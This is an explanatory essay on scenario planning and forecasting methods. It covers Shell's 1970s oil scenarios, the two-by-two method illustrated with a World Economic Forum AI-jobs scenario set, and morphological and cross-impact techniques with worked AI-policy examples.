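# Scenario planning and narrative forecasting for advanced AI

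## What scenarios are and how the practice began

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an uncertain future by describing several futures that could happen, without trying to predict which one will. Defence analysts and oil-company planners developed it between the 1950s and the 1970s. Narrative forecasting, a newer and related practice, describes a single future, usually one the writer finds likely, in detail and with dates. Governments, research institutes and AI researchers now use both to think about advanced AI, which has no series of similar past cases to extrapolate from.

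A *scenario* is a description of a course of events or a future state, offered as possible. One example is a story in which one country steals another's best AI model and both then cut back on safety testing. A *scenario set* is several scenarios meant to be considered together. The UK Government Office for Science, for example, wrote five about AI in 2030, including one in which the technology disappoints. A *point forecast* is a single predicted value or date, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. A *narrative forecast* is a detailed, dated story offered as a best guess or close to it. The best-known one about AI is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company through the years just after publication. When planners call a scenario *plausible*, they mean that it could happen, without saying how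 likely it is.

Four terms recur in AI scenarios. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all such work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

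### Herman Kahn and the paths to nuclear war

In the 1950s, analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, used computers to compare thousands of possible weapons systems under idealised conditions and pick the best. Herman Kahn, one of those analysts, thought this method missed the hardest part of the problem. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) recounts how Kahn and a colleague, Irwin Mann, separated two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance fluctuations, and calculation can handle it. "Real uncertainty" comes from people's different assumptions and goals. For instance, people disagree about how to weigh civilian deaths against military ones, and computing can't settle that disagreement.

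Kahn's tool for real uncertainty was the scenario, a hypothetical sequence of events that shows, step by step, how a situation might come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, compares a scenario to the plot synopsis of a play. Kahn showed the Air Force several routes into a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, some with far worse endings than others, and insisted throughout that none of them was a forecast.

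Kahn left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which sold this way of thinking to businesses. From 1964 it charged companies between $5,000 and $25,000 for reports and seminars on the long-term future, and IBM and Lockheed were among its first clients. Two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, adopted the method and changed it. According to Millett, they began describing alternative end states instead of the paths leading to them. This doesn't quite fit Wack's own writing, which discusses causes at length, but people still use "scenario" in both senses, so the definition above has to cover both.

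A separate tradition developed in France. In the 1950s, the philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger promoted what he called *prospective*, the study of long-term futures as a guide to present choices. It rested on the view that people partly make the future and should ask which one they want. The political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel spread the related idea of *futuribles*, the several futures that might develop from the present.

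### Shell's planners, 1965 to 1973

Shell adopted scenarios because its forecasts covered too few years. In 1965 the company introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system that planned the whole chain from oil well to petrol station six years ahead, the first year in detail and the other five in outline. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), executives soon saw that many of their commitments ran well beyond those six years.

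*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), by the man who led the work, is the most influential account of what came next. Shell's planners first studied the year 2000 as an experiment. In one study, they concluded that the oil market would turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market, with abrupt changes in price, and that the big oil companies might be as slow to adapt as dinosaurs. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead. Wack, who worked for the French subsidiary, built four scenarios from two unknowns: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open its oil market or keep protecting national companies. The scenarios were of little use because combining obvious unknowns led to obvious strategies that contradicted one another.

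In 1971 the planners in London built four scenarios for the whole group and ran into the same trouble. The first was "surprise-free" and came almost unchanged from the old planning system. In the second, oil-producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel when the Tehran price agreement came up for renegotiation in 1975, and economic growth and oil demand fell. The third assumed economic growth at half the rate of the first, and the fourth assumed a shift towards coal and nuclear power. The managers responded "So what!", even though the set was good by textbook standards. It had coverage (it spanned a wide range of relevant futures), and each scenario had internal consistency (no part contradicted another).

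Wack did not attribute this to timidity, since the managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on a well that might be dry. But in drilling they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock formations and familiar ways to spread the risk. The four scenarios contained only raw uncertainty, which gave the managers nothing on which to exercise judgement.

Wack decided that planners needed to distinguish uncertainties from *predetermined elements*, which are the consequences still to come from events that have already happened. In his example, heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin of the Ganges. The flood will reach Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. This is predictable because the rain has already fallen. A planner should find out what has already happened,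 work out what must follow, and only then ask what remains uncertain.

For oil, this meant studying each producing country's interests. Iran's reserves would start to shrink after the mid-1970s, so it would do better to raise prices than to keep raising output. Saudi Arabia had ample oil but could not usefully spend the income from pumping as much as the oil companies wanted, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. The planners concluded that no country had both the reserves and the motive to meet demand. Meanwhile, the yearly growth in oil imports, which had long been one million barrels a day and then rose to two million, was about to speed up. The planners therefore no longer treated a jump in price as uncertain.

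This inference was less certain than the Ganges comparison suggests because, unlike the flow of a river, a cut in oil supply depended on governments seeing their interests as Shell's planners did. Still, the distinction changed the purpose of the scenarios. In September 1972 Wack presented six of them in two families. The A family had a supply disruption in 1975 and three responses to it: private enterprise, government intervention, or no effective response, which led to an energy crisis. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, and was meant to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect that. The planners nicknamed one B scenario "three miracles" because it needed huge oil finds in every region at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves to suit consumers, and no war or accident in a system with no spare capacity.

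### Did Shell foresee the oil shock?

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel. Arab producers cut output and placed an embargo on Israel's supporters, and crude oil rose from around $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks. In a book marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) presents its handling of the crisis as the method's founding success. According to the book, the crisis shocked the world economy but not Shell, whose managers had already imagined it, and the company gained billions of dollars by selling refineries and other installations or choosing not to replace them.

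Wack himself made the narrower claim that his team knew a disruption would come, but not how soon or how high prices would go. Shell's estimates of the timing were wrong, at first by many years. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, found in British government archives that Shell's chairman, David Barran, warned Prime Minister Edward Heath in October 1971 of a world energy crisis ten to twenty-five years away. A year later, the planners had moved the expected date to 1975.

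They also underestimated the price. Michael Jefferson, an economist who joined the scenario team in January 1974, later reviewed the internal scenario books. His *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) reports that a Shell paper of January 1971 treated an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 as inconceivable. Even in the scenario book of January 1973, the highest price was $6.15, in a scenario named "Energy Crisis". In May 1973 the team issued a further study built on one scenario of serious disruption, which the team itself called an extreme assumption.

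Others did worse. The historian Nuno Luis Madureira, in *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, edited by Bösch and Graf (2014), searched Western archives for anyone who saw the shock coming. Expert committees in government and public corporations typically expected oil to be $3 to $4.50 a barrel in 1985, at 1971 prices. Three men came closest: Wack, his Shell colleague Ted Newland, and James Akins of the US State Department. None of them foresaw how far prices would jump, or the recession and inflation that followed. The boldest figure came from Heath's policy unit, the Central Policy Review Staff, in a May 1973 report that drew on Shell's scenarios and went beyond them. The unit's head, Victor Rothschild, had recently retired as Shell's research director.

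| Whose expectation | When | Price per barrel | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell forecasting paper | January 1971 | at most $2.75 by 1975 | Jefferson |
| Shell, highest scenario | January 1973 | $6.15 | Jefferson |
| Wack and Newland; Akins | before October 1973 | about $5 by 1975, $7–8 by 1985 | Bösch and Graf |
| British policy unit, "CRISIS" scenario | May 1973 | $9 | Turnbull |
| Actual price | weeks after October 1973 | about $11 | Shell |

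How much credit Shell deserves also depends on what caused the 1973 oil shock, and historians still disagree about that. Some stress the war and the political aims of Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Others point to a market so tight that prices had to rise anyway, or to producing governments that had taken control of their oil and had reason to conserve it. Shell's planners considered both the tight market and the producers' reasons to conserve, but they gave little weight to war, which determined when the shock came.

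For the claim to hold, Shell had to act on the disruption as well as foresee it. Wack admitted that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were preparing for the A scenarios. This failure led him to redefine his job as changing how managers pictured the world, rather than producing good documents. The 1973 scenarios made the disruption the baseline and added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could measure how much they would regret preparing too early. Wack thought this version worked. But he also wrote that the events of October convinced any managers who still doubted, so some were persuaded only after the shock, which cannot count as preparation for it.

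When the scenarios did influence Shell's investments, the results were mixed. The 1971 work had envisaged a larger share for coal and nuclear energy. Jefferson traces Shell's costly 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of gas-cooled reactor, to that work. By 1981 Shell had concluded that the reactor could not be built profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back Shell's share. The head of Shell's planning department later recalled that the work of Newland and his colleagues had led directly to the company's investments in coal and nuclear power. But Jefferson also credits the scenario team with curbing ill-founded enthusiasm for new refineries and chemical plants.

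Jefferson has a stake in the dispute. He says he privately told Barran to expect $10 to $12, and he thinks Wack and Newland were incorrigible optimists who took too much of the credit. But his figures come from internal books that carry dates, while Wack published his account twelve years after the event. The two also disagree about when the famous image of "the rapids", the turbulent water Shell was about to enter, first appeared. Wack puts it in the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson says a colleague, Gareth Price, coined the term and that it entered the scenario books in October 1974, a year after the shock.

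Fosbrook explains how the stronger version of the story spread. Articles by Shell insiders in 1979 and 1980 described scenarios as a fairly ordinary business tool and did not mention Wack. His reputation as a visionary grew after he published his own articles in 1985, and especially after 1989, when a New York publisher commissioned the journalist Art Kleiner to write about him. Kleiner then ghostwrote the best-known books by two other Shell planners, including Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View*. Fosbrook treats Shell's foresight as an urban legend and its financial benefit as unproven. Turnbull thinks this goes too far, because Wack's papers show that the scenarios did influence the company. The evidence best supports the more modest claim that Shell's planners recognised the direction of change earlier than most, got its date and size wrong, and persuaded a minority of their colleagues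 in time.

### Scenarios as instruments of influence

Some historians think that judging Shell's scenarios as forecasts overlooks how the company used them. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, argues that Shell used them to win over its own managers, Western governments and the public when its position was under threat. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, was claiming control over a limited resource, and the Club of Rome's report *The Limits to Growth* had popularised the idea that growth has limits. Shell's scenarios repeatedly contrasted an attractive world of open markets led by multinational companies with a grim one of protectionism and state control. Planners showed the early sets to officials in London and Washington to alert them to OPEC. Andersson cautions that the archive contains almost nothing on the climate effects of burning oil before the late 1980s, so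 it cannot establish whether Shell played down early warnings.

In May 1973 a Shell study recommended that consuming countries save energy, reasoning that countries that visibly could manage with less oil would weaken OPEC's bargaining position and have less cause to nationalise or regulate the oil companies. Turnbull traces this idea to the policy unit of the British prime minister, Edward Heath, where an employee on loan from Shell wrote the report on energy conservation. Shell's access to government did not guarantee that officials would follow its advice. When its head of planning came to brief them in December 1973, the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk. The Treasury objected that higher electricity prices would upset its budgeting, and the trade department could not see why saving energy mattered more than saving steel or food.

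The planners could have been sincere in all this. Wack wrote openly that he wanted to change how powerful people saw the world, and regretted that his team had not yet learned to do it with governments. But a scenario can succeed as persuasion even when its prices and dates are wrong, so readers should ask who wrote it and what they hoped it would achieve.

### Five views of what a scenario is for

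Scenarios have been used to make managers question their assumptions, to guide cabinet decisions, and, since then, for other purposes. Much of the current argument about AI scenarios comes from judging work done for one purpose by the standards of another.

Wack treated scenarios as an aid to thought, and Shell still says its scenarios help senior management think about long-term challenges. Two of Kahn's RAND colleagues, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, took a more formal approach, studying how each development would make others more or less likely. Such work led to the view that a scenario is a consistent combination of assumptions, which a computer can help find. AI 2027 offered a dated forecast, which events can contradict. In Berger's tradition, a scenario can be a plan for getting from the present to a future that people want. People who run war games or write fiction treat a scenario as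 an experience that players or readers can have before anything like it happens.

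## Scenarios as aids to thought, built by intuitive logics

Wack began his case for scenarios by arguing that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Managers learn to rely on them, and then the forecasts fail at turning points, when a company most needs warning. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent. Wack did not expect better forecasters to solve this problem, because past behaviour no longer pointed to a single right projection.

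Planners could improve the picture of the world in a manager's head, which Wack called the "microcosm". Managers consider only the actions that make sense within that picture. During a sabbatical in Japan, Wack noticed that Nippon Steel saw the steel market differently from the French steelmaker Usinor, and that each company acted rationally given what it saw. On this view, a scenario succeeds when it leads a manager to notice an assumption and revise it, even if its events never happen.

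Peter Schwartz and Kees van der Heijden, both former Shell planners, and the business scholar Paul Schoemaker developed this idea further. Van der Heijden stressed group learning, in which colleagues compare their theories with their experience to find where the two differ. Schoemaker was interested in how scenarios help people recognise faint early signs of change.

Accuracy therefore seems the wrong test for scenarios, and there is also a logical argument against it. If four scenarios are mutually exclusive, at most one can come true. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, add that any detailed scenario has an infinitesimal chance of happening exactly as written. Every scenario set would therefore fail if judged as a forecast, including the useful ones.

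A scenario can get dates and prices wrong and still help, but it does harm if it gives managers a false account of how their industry works. Good judgement, as Wack explained it, depends on a mental map that matches the fundamentals of the real world. Shell benefited because its planners were roughly right about the interests of oil producers, but it lost money because they were wrong about the prospects of nuclear power.

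### The method, step by step

Planners call the standard way of building such scenarios *intuitive logics*. It relies on structured discussion and judgement about cause and effect, without calculating probabilities. *Scenario planning with a sociological eye* (MacKay and Stoyanova, 2016) describes it as the most commonly adopted scenario method, and *Working with Scenarios* (Wright and Cairns, 2011) traces its basic form to Schwartz, van der Heijden and consultancies such as Global Business Network. The number of steps varies, but *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method* (Wright, Bradfield and Cairns) lists eight, from setting the agenda to writing the stories.

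A team, usually of senior managers with an outside facilitator, first agrees on a focal question and a date, such as what could happen to a property company's market over the next ten years. Working first alone and then together, members list driving forces, which are the trends and actors that could shape the answer. They group related forces into clusters and draw arrows to show which force affects which. In one teaching example from Wright and colleagues, the cluster "level of growth in inner city housing" contains interest rates, funding for construction, the supply of cheap brownfield land and developers' interest in city projects. For each cluster, the team describes two extreme but plausible outcomes.

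Next the team plots every cluster on a chart by impact and predictability. Clusters with a large impact and a predictable outcome can go into every scenario. The two clusters that combine the greatest impact with the greatest uncertainty become the axes of a two-by-two matrix. Each axis has two outcomes, so the matrix has four quadrants, and each quadrant becomes a scenario.

The wording of the axes affects which scenarios a team can consider. A guide from UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, recommends clear and specific extremes, and gives "rapid, equitable adoption" of AI against "slow, uneven adoption" as an example. This axis combines speed with fairness, so a team that used it would have no place for a world that adopts AI quickly but unequally, which many people would consider likely.

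Subgroups then write the storylines, setting out the main events in each, their order and why one leads to another. The team stress-tests its strategic options by drawing up a table of options against scenarios and asking how each option would perform in each scenario. If an option does well in only one scenario, choosing it means relying on that scenario to happen.

The last step is to choose early-warning signs, which are observable changes that would suggest the world is moving towards one scenario rather than another. A sign is useful only if it differs between scenarios. If profits rise in all four, watching profits will not help. *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) reviews case studies of the phone maker Nokia and the oil company Statoil, in which Rafael Ramírez and colleagues argued that monitoring such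 signs gives top managers a continuous service, whereas scenario exercises alone are occasional. Naming a sign in advance also restores some of the accountability that the argument against accuracy removed, because the planner can turn out to be wrong.

### A worked example: jobs in 2030

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a clear two-by-two scenario set about AI. The Forum wrote it for companies, and its focal question is how AI and workers' skills could change jobs by 2030. In a survey of chief strategy officers, 72 per cent named the commercialisation of AI and other new technologies among the most influential trends of the next five years, and 24 per cent named talent shortages and workforce change. These two trends correspond closely to the axes. The Forum asked respondents only about impact, however, and published no ranking by uncertainty,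 which the method also requires.

The first axis is AI advancement, meaning the pace and scale of progress in AI's capabilities and autonomy, and its outcomes are "exponential" and "incremental". The second is workforce readiness, meaning how many workers have the skills for an economy built around AI, and its outcomes are "widespread" and "limited".

| Scenario | AI advancement | Workforce readiness | Work in 2030 | Economy in 2030 |
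|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | Many occupations have gone; workers supervise fleets of AI agents | Global growth nears double digits, but wages fall in most sectors |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Limited | Technology does over half of all tasks, and nearly 90% in the most exposed sectors | Profits rise while unemployment jumps |
| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Widespread | People use AI for particular tasks; over 40% of skills have changed | Productivity grows steadily after an AI investment bubble bursts |
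| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Limited | Routine jobs shrink and skilled trades gain value | Growth is patchy and favours a few firms and regions |

The storyline of The Age of Displacement adds a chain of causes to its quadrant. A reader can disagree with any link in the chain, which is difficult with a bare prediction that unemployment will rise. In this scenario, schools and training systems fail to produce people who can work with the new AI, so companies automate to fill the gap, and automation becomes cheaper than retraining. Displaced workers crowd into gig work and jobs that depend on human contact, and pay falls there as well. Tax revenue shrinks just as governments need more money for unemployment and retraining.

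The Forum drew nine "no-regret" strategies from the four stories and suggests they could help businesses prepare for any of them. One is to invest in collaboration between people and AI and in "agentic workflows", work processes that AI agents carry out with some independence. Yet in The Age of Displacement, opportunities for people and AI to complement each other disappear by 2030. In Stalled Progress, companies risk having committed too much to AI, and end-to-end agentic systems succeed at only a few leading firms. A company could easily regret this investment in either scenario, and a table comparing the options across scenarios would have shown the problem.

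The set also includes eight indicators that could serve as early-warning signs, such as the unemployment rate (5 per cent) and the share of businesses scaling up AI agents (23 per cent). Arrows show the direction of each indicator in each scenario, but the Forum calls them illustrative and sets no thresholds. Unemployment would help to tell Supercharged Progress from The Age of Displacement, but profit margins wouldn't because they rise in both. The axes are harder to track. No standard global measure of AI literacy exists, so nobody can say with confidence how ready the workforce is. For AI capability, the Forum uses the average score of the top five models on MMMU, a test of reasoning about text and images. That score is already 84.2 out of 100, which leaves little room to distinguish exponential progress from incremental progress.

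The matrix has no axis for several large questions. The Forum calls the convergence of AI and robotics a critical uncertainty that could affect manual and office workers alike, but the matrix does not vary it. Both incremental scenarios include a fall in the value of AI companies and neither exponential one does, so no scenario combines a financial crash with rapid technical progress. Control over AI varies with the skills axis. Open-source competition keeps AI agents cheap when workers are ready, whereas a handful of companies as powerful as states control the leading models and set the cost of automation when they are not. It isn't obvious why workers' skills should decide this, and a company that depends on one AI supplier would want to consider a scenario that combines a skilled workforce with a concentrated industry.

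### Objections to the two-by-two

These gaps follow from the number of possible combinations. Suppose a workshop produces ten clusters with two outcomes each. The outcomes can combine in 1,024 ways, and the team could choose its axes from 45 different pairs of clusters. Each quadrant leaves the other eight clusters open, so it contains 256 possible worlds, and the storyline describes only one of them. Wright and Goodwin point out that the uncertainties left off the axes could have produced quite different scenarios.

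Practitioners can answer that the other uncertainties still appear in the storylines, and that a manager can think hard about four stories but not a thousand. This is a fair defence of having few scenarios, but it doesn't show that the team picked the right four. Planners who want to handle more uncertainties at once usually turn to computers.

After his two-by-two scenarios for France, Wack turned to research on predetermined elements. He gave up the simple version of the method, which is what a team uses when it fills in a matrix in an afternoon.

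A second difficulty arises when the axes influence each other. The method calls for largely independent clusters, because otherwise one quadrant may be close to impossible. The Forum's axes are not independent. It defines readiness relative to an AI-driven economy, so faster AI raises the standard workers must meet. Supercharged Progress therefore requires a radical redesign of education and training to take effect within about four years of publication. In the Co-Pilot Economy, by contrast, early job losses help readiness by prompting investment in training.

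An improbable quadrant can still be instructive if planners say it is improbable. Shell's "three miracles" scenario worked because managers could see how much would have to go right for it to happen. The Forum presents all four of its futures as plausible, without marking any as harder to reach.

Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, show that even planners within the intuitive logics school interpret the matrix in two ways, which the subtitle calls "grid" and "frames". The words suggest that in a grid, each axis is a scale and each quadrant is a region the world might enter, which would make a correlation between the axes a serious fault. A frame would be a way of looking at a situation, and it can be useful even if the world never comes to resemble it. Ramirez and Wilkinson don't reject the method, but they think its apparent simplicity hides choices that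 planners ought to make openly.

Results also depend on who takes part. Wright and Goodwin cite research by Frances O'Brien, who found that participants repeatedly chose economic factors such as exchange rates and interest rates, along with whatever was in the news. Junior staff may keep quiet about views that their managers would dislike, and the basic method has no safeguard against this. Most of the 32 outside contributors the Forum names work for large companies, and none comes from a trade union or a leading AI developer. Three work for Pearson, Udemy and Cornerstone OnDemand, which sell training or learning software, though this does not show that they biased the result. Union officials might have chosen bargaining power as the second axis, and AI researchers might have chosen whether people can control the systems.

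The hardest objection to answer is that the claim to have changed minds is difficult to disprove. A scenario's makers can take credit for foresight if events resemble it and say that the exercise broadened people's thinking if they don't. When Shell's managers ignored later scenarios, Wack always gave the same reason, that the planners had not designed them around managers' deepest concerns. That may be true, but he could have said the same of any failure. Wright and colleagues also note in their 2019 review that practitioners publish mostly success stories.

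Still, researchers could in principle test the claim by recording what managers believe and intend before an exercise and comparing it with what they believe and do afterwards. Wack made a rough check of this kind when he estimated how many Shell decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios, and he counted the result as a failure. Many later users of the method have not risked such a check.

### Proposed repairs

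Most proposed repairs add steps to the method without changing its core. Wright and Goodwin's "backwards logic" starts from an organisation's objectives instead of its surroundings. The team imagines extremely good and bad results for each objective and asks what could cause them. For example, a safety scare about the company's main product might cause a collapse in cash flow. People think of more causes when they assume that the bad result has already happened. The team then tries to make the result more extreme, and must write down its reasons if it decides that this is implausible. The procedure can uncover threats that neither axis would have suggested.

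Other repairs concern the participants. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns describe a procedure in which each subgroup criticises the other groups' scenarios before anyone finalises them. In an experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups that used organised disagreement of this kind rated their own decisions more highly than groups that sought consensus, but this does not establish that the decisions were better. A further addition, the critical scenario method, has the team ask who gains and loses in each story, and who has the power to bring that about.

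*Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis* (Derbyshire and Wright, 2017) found that scenario teams concentrate too much on events that trigger other events. Its version of the method also has teams look for the laws and institutions that permit or block a change, the motives of powerful people, and the points where gradual change becomes sudden.

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns (2013), in *Does the intuitive logics method*, concluded that the basic method and most of its enhancements aim at understanding causes and challenging conventional thinking, but do not directly address decisions. They therefore consider "scenario planning" a misnomer. The exception they found was multi-attribute value analysis. In its simple form, a team with three strategies and four scenarios ranks all twelve combinations on each objective, such as profit or market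 share, adds up the ranks for each strategy, and provisionally picks the strategy with the best total. This forces the team to compare its options openly. But the ranks are unweighted, so a very unlikely scenario counts as much as the most likely one.

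## Scenarios as computed combinations of assumptions

A two-by-two matrix varies two uncertainties and leaves the storyline writers to settle the rest, while formal methods vary all the uncertainties. A team lists each one with its possible outcomes and judges how well each pair of outcomes fits together. A computer then searches for combinations without conflicts, and the team writes its stories from those.

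The main argument for computing scenarios is that people can't search through all the combinations of assumptions in their heads. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) gives the example of a modest study with ten factors. Each factor can influence the other nine, which makes 90 possible influences, and in practice about half of them matter. If each factor has three possible outcomes, there are 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, far too many to discuss in a workshop.

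Weimer-Jehle also draws on psychology, including George Miller's 1956 conclusion that people can handle about seven items at once. Later research suggests fewer. But Miller's experiments involved tasks such as repeating lists, which are very different from reasoning about an industry. Weimer-Jehle takes a closer comparison from the researcher Vanessa Schweizer, who points to predictions about individual people, such as whether an offender will commit another crime. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with fixed rules on such questions since the 1950s, and the evidence favours the rules. But they could check which predictions came true, and nobody has a comparable record for scenarios. The comparison is a reason to try formal methods, but it doesn't show that they produce better scenarios.

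The other argument is that outsiders can audit a written procedure. If a workshop's scenarios omit a possible future, a reader can't tell whether the team rejected it or never thought of it. With a formal method, the reader can look up the judgement that excluded it. Ritchey (2013), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports trials in which different groups judged the same table of possibilities, and comparing their answers helped show where they understood the problem differently.

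### Morphological analysis: striking out what cannot go together

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis from the 1940s onwards and applied it to subjects as different as jet engines and space law. A team using the method lists the uncertainties, gives each a few possible states, and multiplies the numbers of states to count the combinations. With two states each, n uncertainties give 2^n combinations, which is 32 for five uncertainties and more than a million for twenty.

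The team then checks each pair of states and rules out those that can't coexist. Ritchey's example is a study of what Sweden should do with its bomb shelters after the Cold War. A simplified version had six uncertainties and 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 2,304 combinations, and the full version had more than 500,000. Giving everyone a shelter of the same quality conflicts with giving some regions priority, so the analysts could discard every combination that contained both policies.

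Checking pairs saves work because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. The simplified shelter table contains 201 pairs of states, so 201 judgements are enough to sort all 2,304 combinations. With n two-state uncertainties there are 2n(n − 1) pairs, or 760 for twenty uncertainties. Each pair the team strikes out removes a quarter of all combinations. The saving disappears when there are few uncertainties. The exercise behind the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) used five, which give 40 pairs but only 32 combinations, and it narrowed the combinations to 5.

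The pairwise check also exposes vague definitions. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) presents this benefit alongside removing incompatible combinations. For instance, a team checking whether the UNDP guide's "slow, uneven adoption" is compatible with high unemployment would soon notice that the phrase combines two outcomes.

Ritchey gives three grounds for striking out a pair of states: they contradict each other logically, they are highly improbable together judging from experience, or people find the combination ethically or politically unacceptable. He tells teams to leave the third ground until later, because an unacceptable future can still happen. A team that strikes out a pair as highly improbable is judging probability, even if it publishes its scenarios without probabilities.

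The method can also only combine states that somebody has listed, and a Shell team in January 1971 is unlikely to have listed an oil price of $11. Because the method checks states in pairs, it can miss conflicts among three or more. For example, a government can do any two of cutting taxes, raising spending and balancing its budget, but it will struggle to do all three at once.

### Cross-impact analysis: adding probabilities

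Morphological analysis records whether two states can coexist, but not whether one makes the other more likely. In 1966 Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer set out to build forecasts from judgements about how one event changes the probability of another. Their first version was a game called *Future*, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they flipped the card to see how much more or less likely other events had become. Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program in 1968.

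*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes the procedure that grew out of this work. Experts first estimate the probability that each event will happen by a certain year. Then, for every pair, they estimate how probable one event would be if the other happened. In the more common version, experts already take the other events into account in their first estimates. The two sets of estimates must then be consistent with each other, which can be checked with simple arithmetic.

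Gordon's example has one event with a probability of 50 per cent and another with 60 per cent. Suppose the first is a treaty on AI and the second is a serious AI accident. In 100 imagined futures, 50 contain a treaty and 60 contain an accident, so at least 10 must contain both. No more than 50 can contain both, because only 50 contain a treaty. For any two events A and B, the general rule is:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

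The probability of both events also can't be less than zero. Dividing the limits on this probability by P(B) gives the limits on the probability of A if B happens. In the example, the probability of a treaty after an accident must lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 17 and 83 per cent. An expert who answers 5 per cent has contradicted the earlier estimates and must decide which number to change. Gordon regards what experts learn from resolving such contradictions as one of the main benefits of the exercise.

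Estimates can pass the test for every pair and still be inconsistent as a whole. For example, an expert might give each of three rival companies a 50 per cent chance of being the first to build AGI. Only one company can be first, so the chance that any two both are is 0, which the rule allows because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But the three chances add up to 150 per cent, when the total can't exceed 100 per cent.

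Once the estimates are in place, a computer simulates many futures. In each run, it picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether the event happens. It then adjusts the odds of the remaining events and repeats this until it has covered every event. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose an event has a probability of 25 per cent, which would rise to 60 per cent if another event happened. Its odds would rise from 0.33 to 1.5, so the program multiplies them by 4.5 when the other event happens. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes its new probability.

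Gordon's worked example, on the chemical industry, shows that the design of the simulation also affects the result. His illustrative estimates put the chance of declining returns on conventional research at 20 per cent, rising to 40 per cent if governments intervene more in innovation. When he made that intervention certain and ran the program, the result was 29 per cent, probably because the program decides events in random order. In about half of the runs, it reaches the intervention only after deciding whether returns decline, which is too late for the adjustment to matter, so the result falls near 30 per cent, the average of 20 and 40. The other three events also moved about half as far as the estimates implied. A planner who read the 29 per cent as the effect of government intervention would underestimate the effect the experts had estimated.

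Gordon acknowledges other weaknesses in the method. Forty events require 1,560 conditional estimates, and he notes that the experts may tire before they finish. He adds that no one has proved that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones.

### Cross-impact balances: looking for combinations that sustain themselves

Critics objected that rough expert judgements could not support such elaborate calculations. In 2001, Weimer-Jehle developed an alternative that is less demanding for experts, cross-impact balances (CIB), for a study of Europe's electricity markets. He published it in 2006. Instead of estimating probabilities, experts score how strongly each state of one uncertainty promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). CIB users call the uncertainties *descriptors*.

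*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives the rule for finding scenarios. A scenario has one chosen state for each descriptor. Each possible state of a descriptor has a total, which is the sum of the scores it receives from the chosen states of all the other descriptors. The scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor, no alternative state has a higher total than the chosen one, meaning that the combined influence of the other descriptors does not favor a change.

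In an invented example with three descriptors, AI capabilities grow fast or slowly, cooperation between countries is high or low, and safety rules are strict or lax. The scores in the table show how strongly each state in the left-hand column pushes towards an outcome. The opposite outcome always gets the opposite score, so low cooperation scores +2 for fast growth and −2 for slow growth.

| If this is the case | Push towards fast growth | Push towards high cooperation | Push towards strict rules |
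|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | – | −1 | +1 |
| Slow growth | – | +1 | −1 |
| High cooperation | −1 | – | +2 |
| Low cooperation | +2 | – | −2 |
| Strict rules | −2 | +1 | – |
| Lax rules | +1 | −1 | – |

Each score stands for a claim about the world. For instance, the +2 from low cooperation to fast growth stands for the claim that rival states race each other, and the +1 from fast growth to strict rules for the claim that rapid progress alarms governments into regulating.

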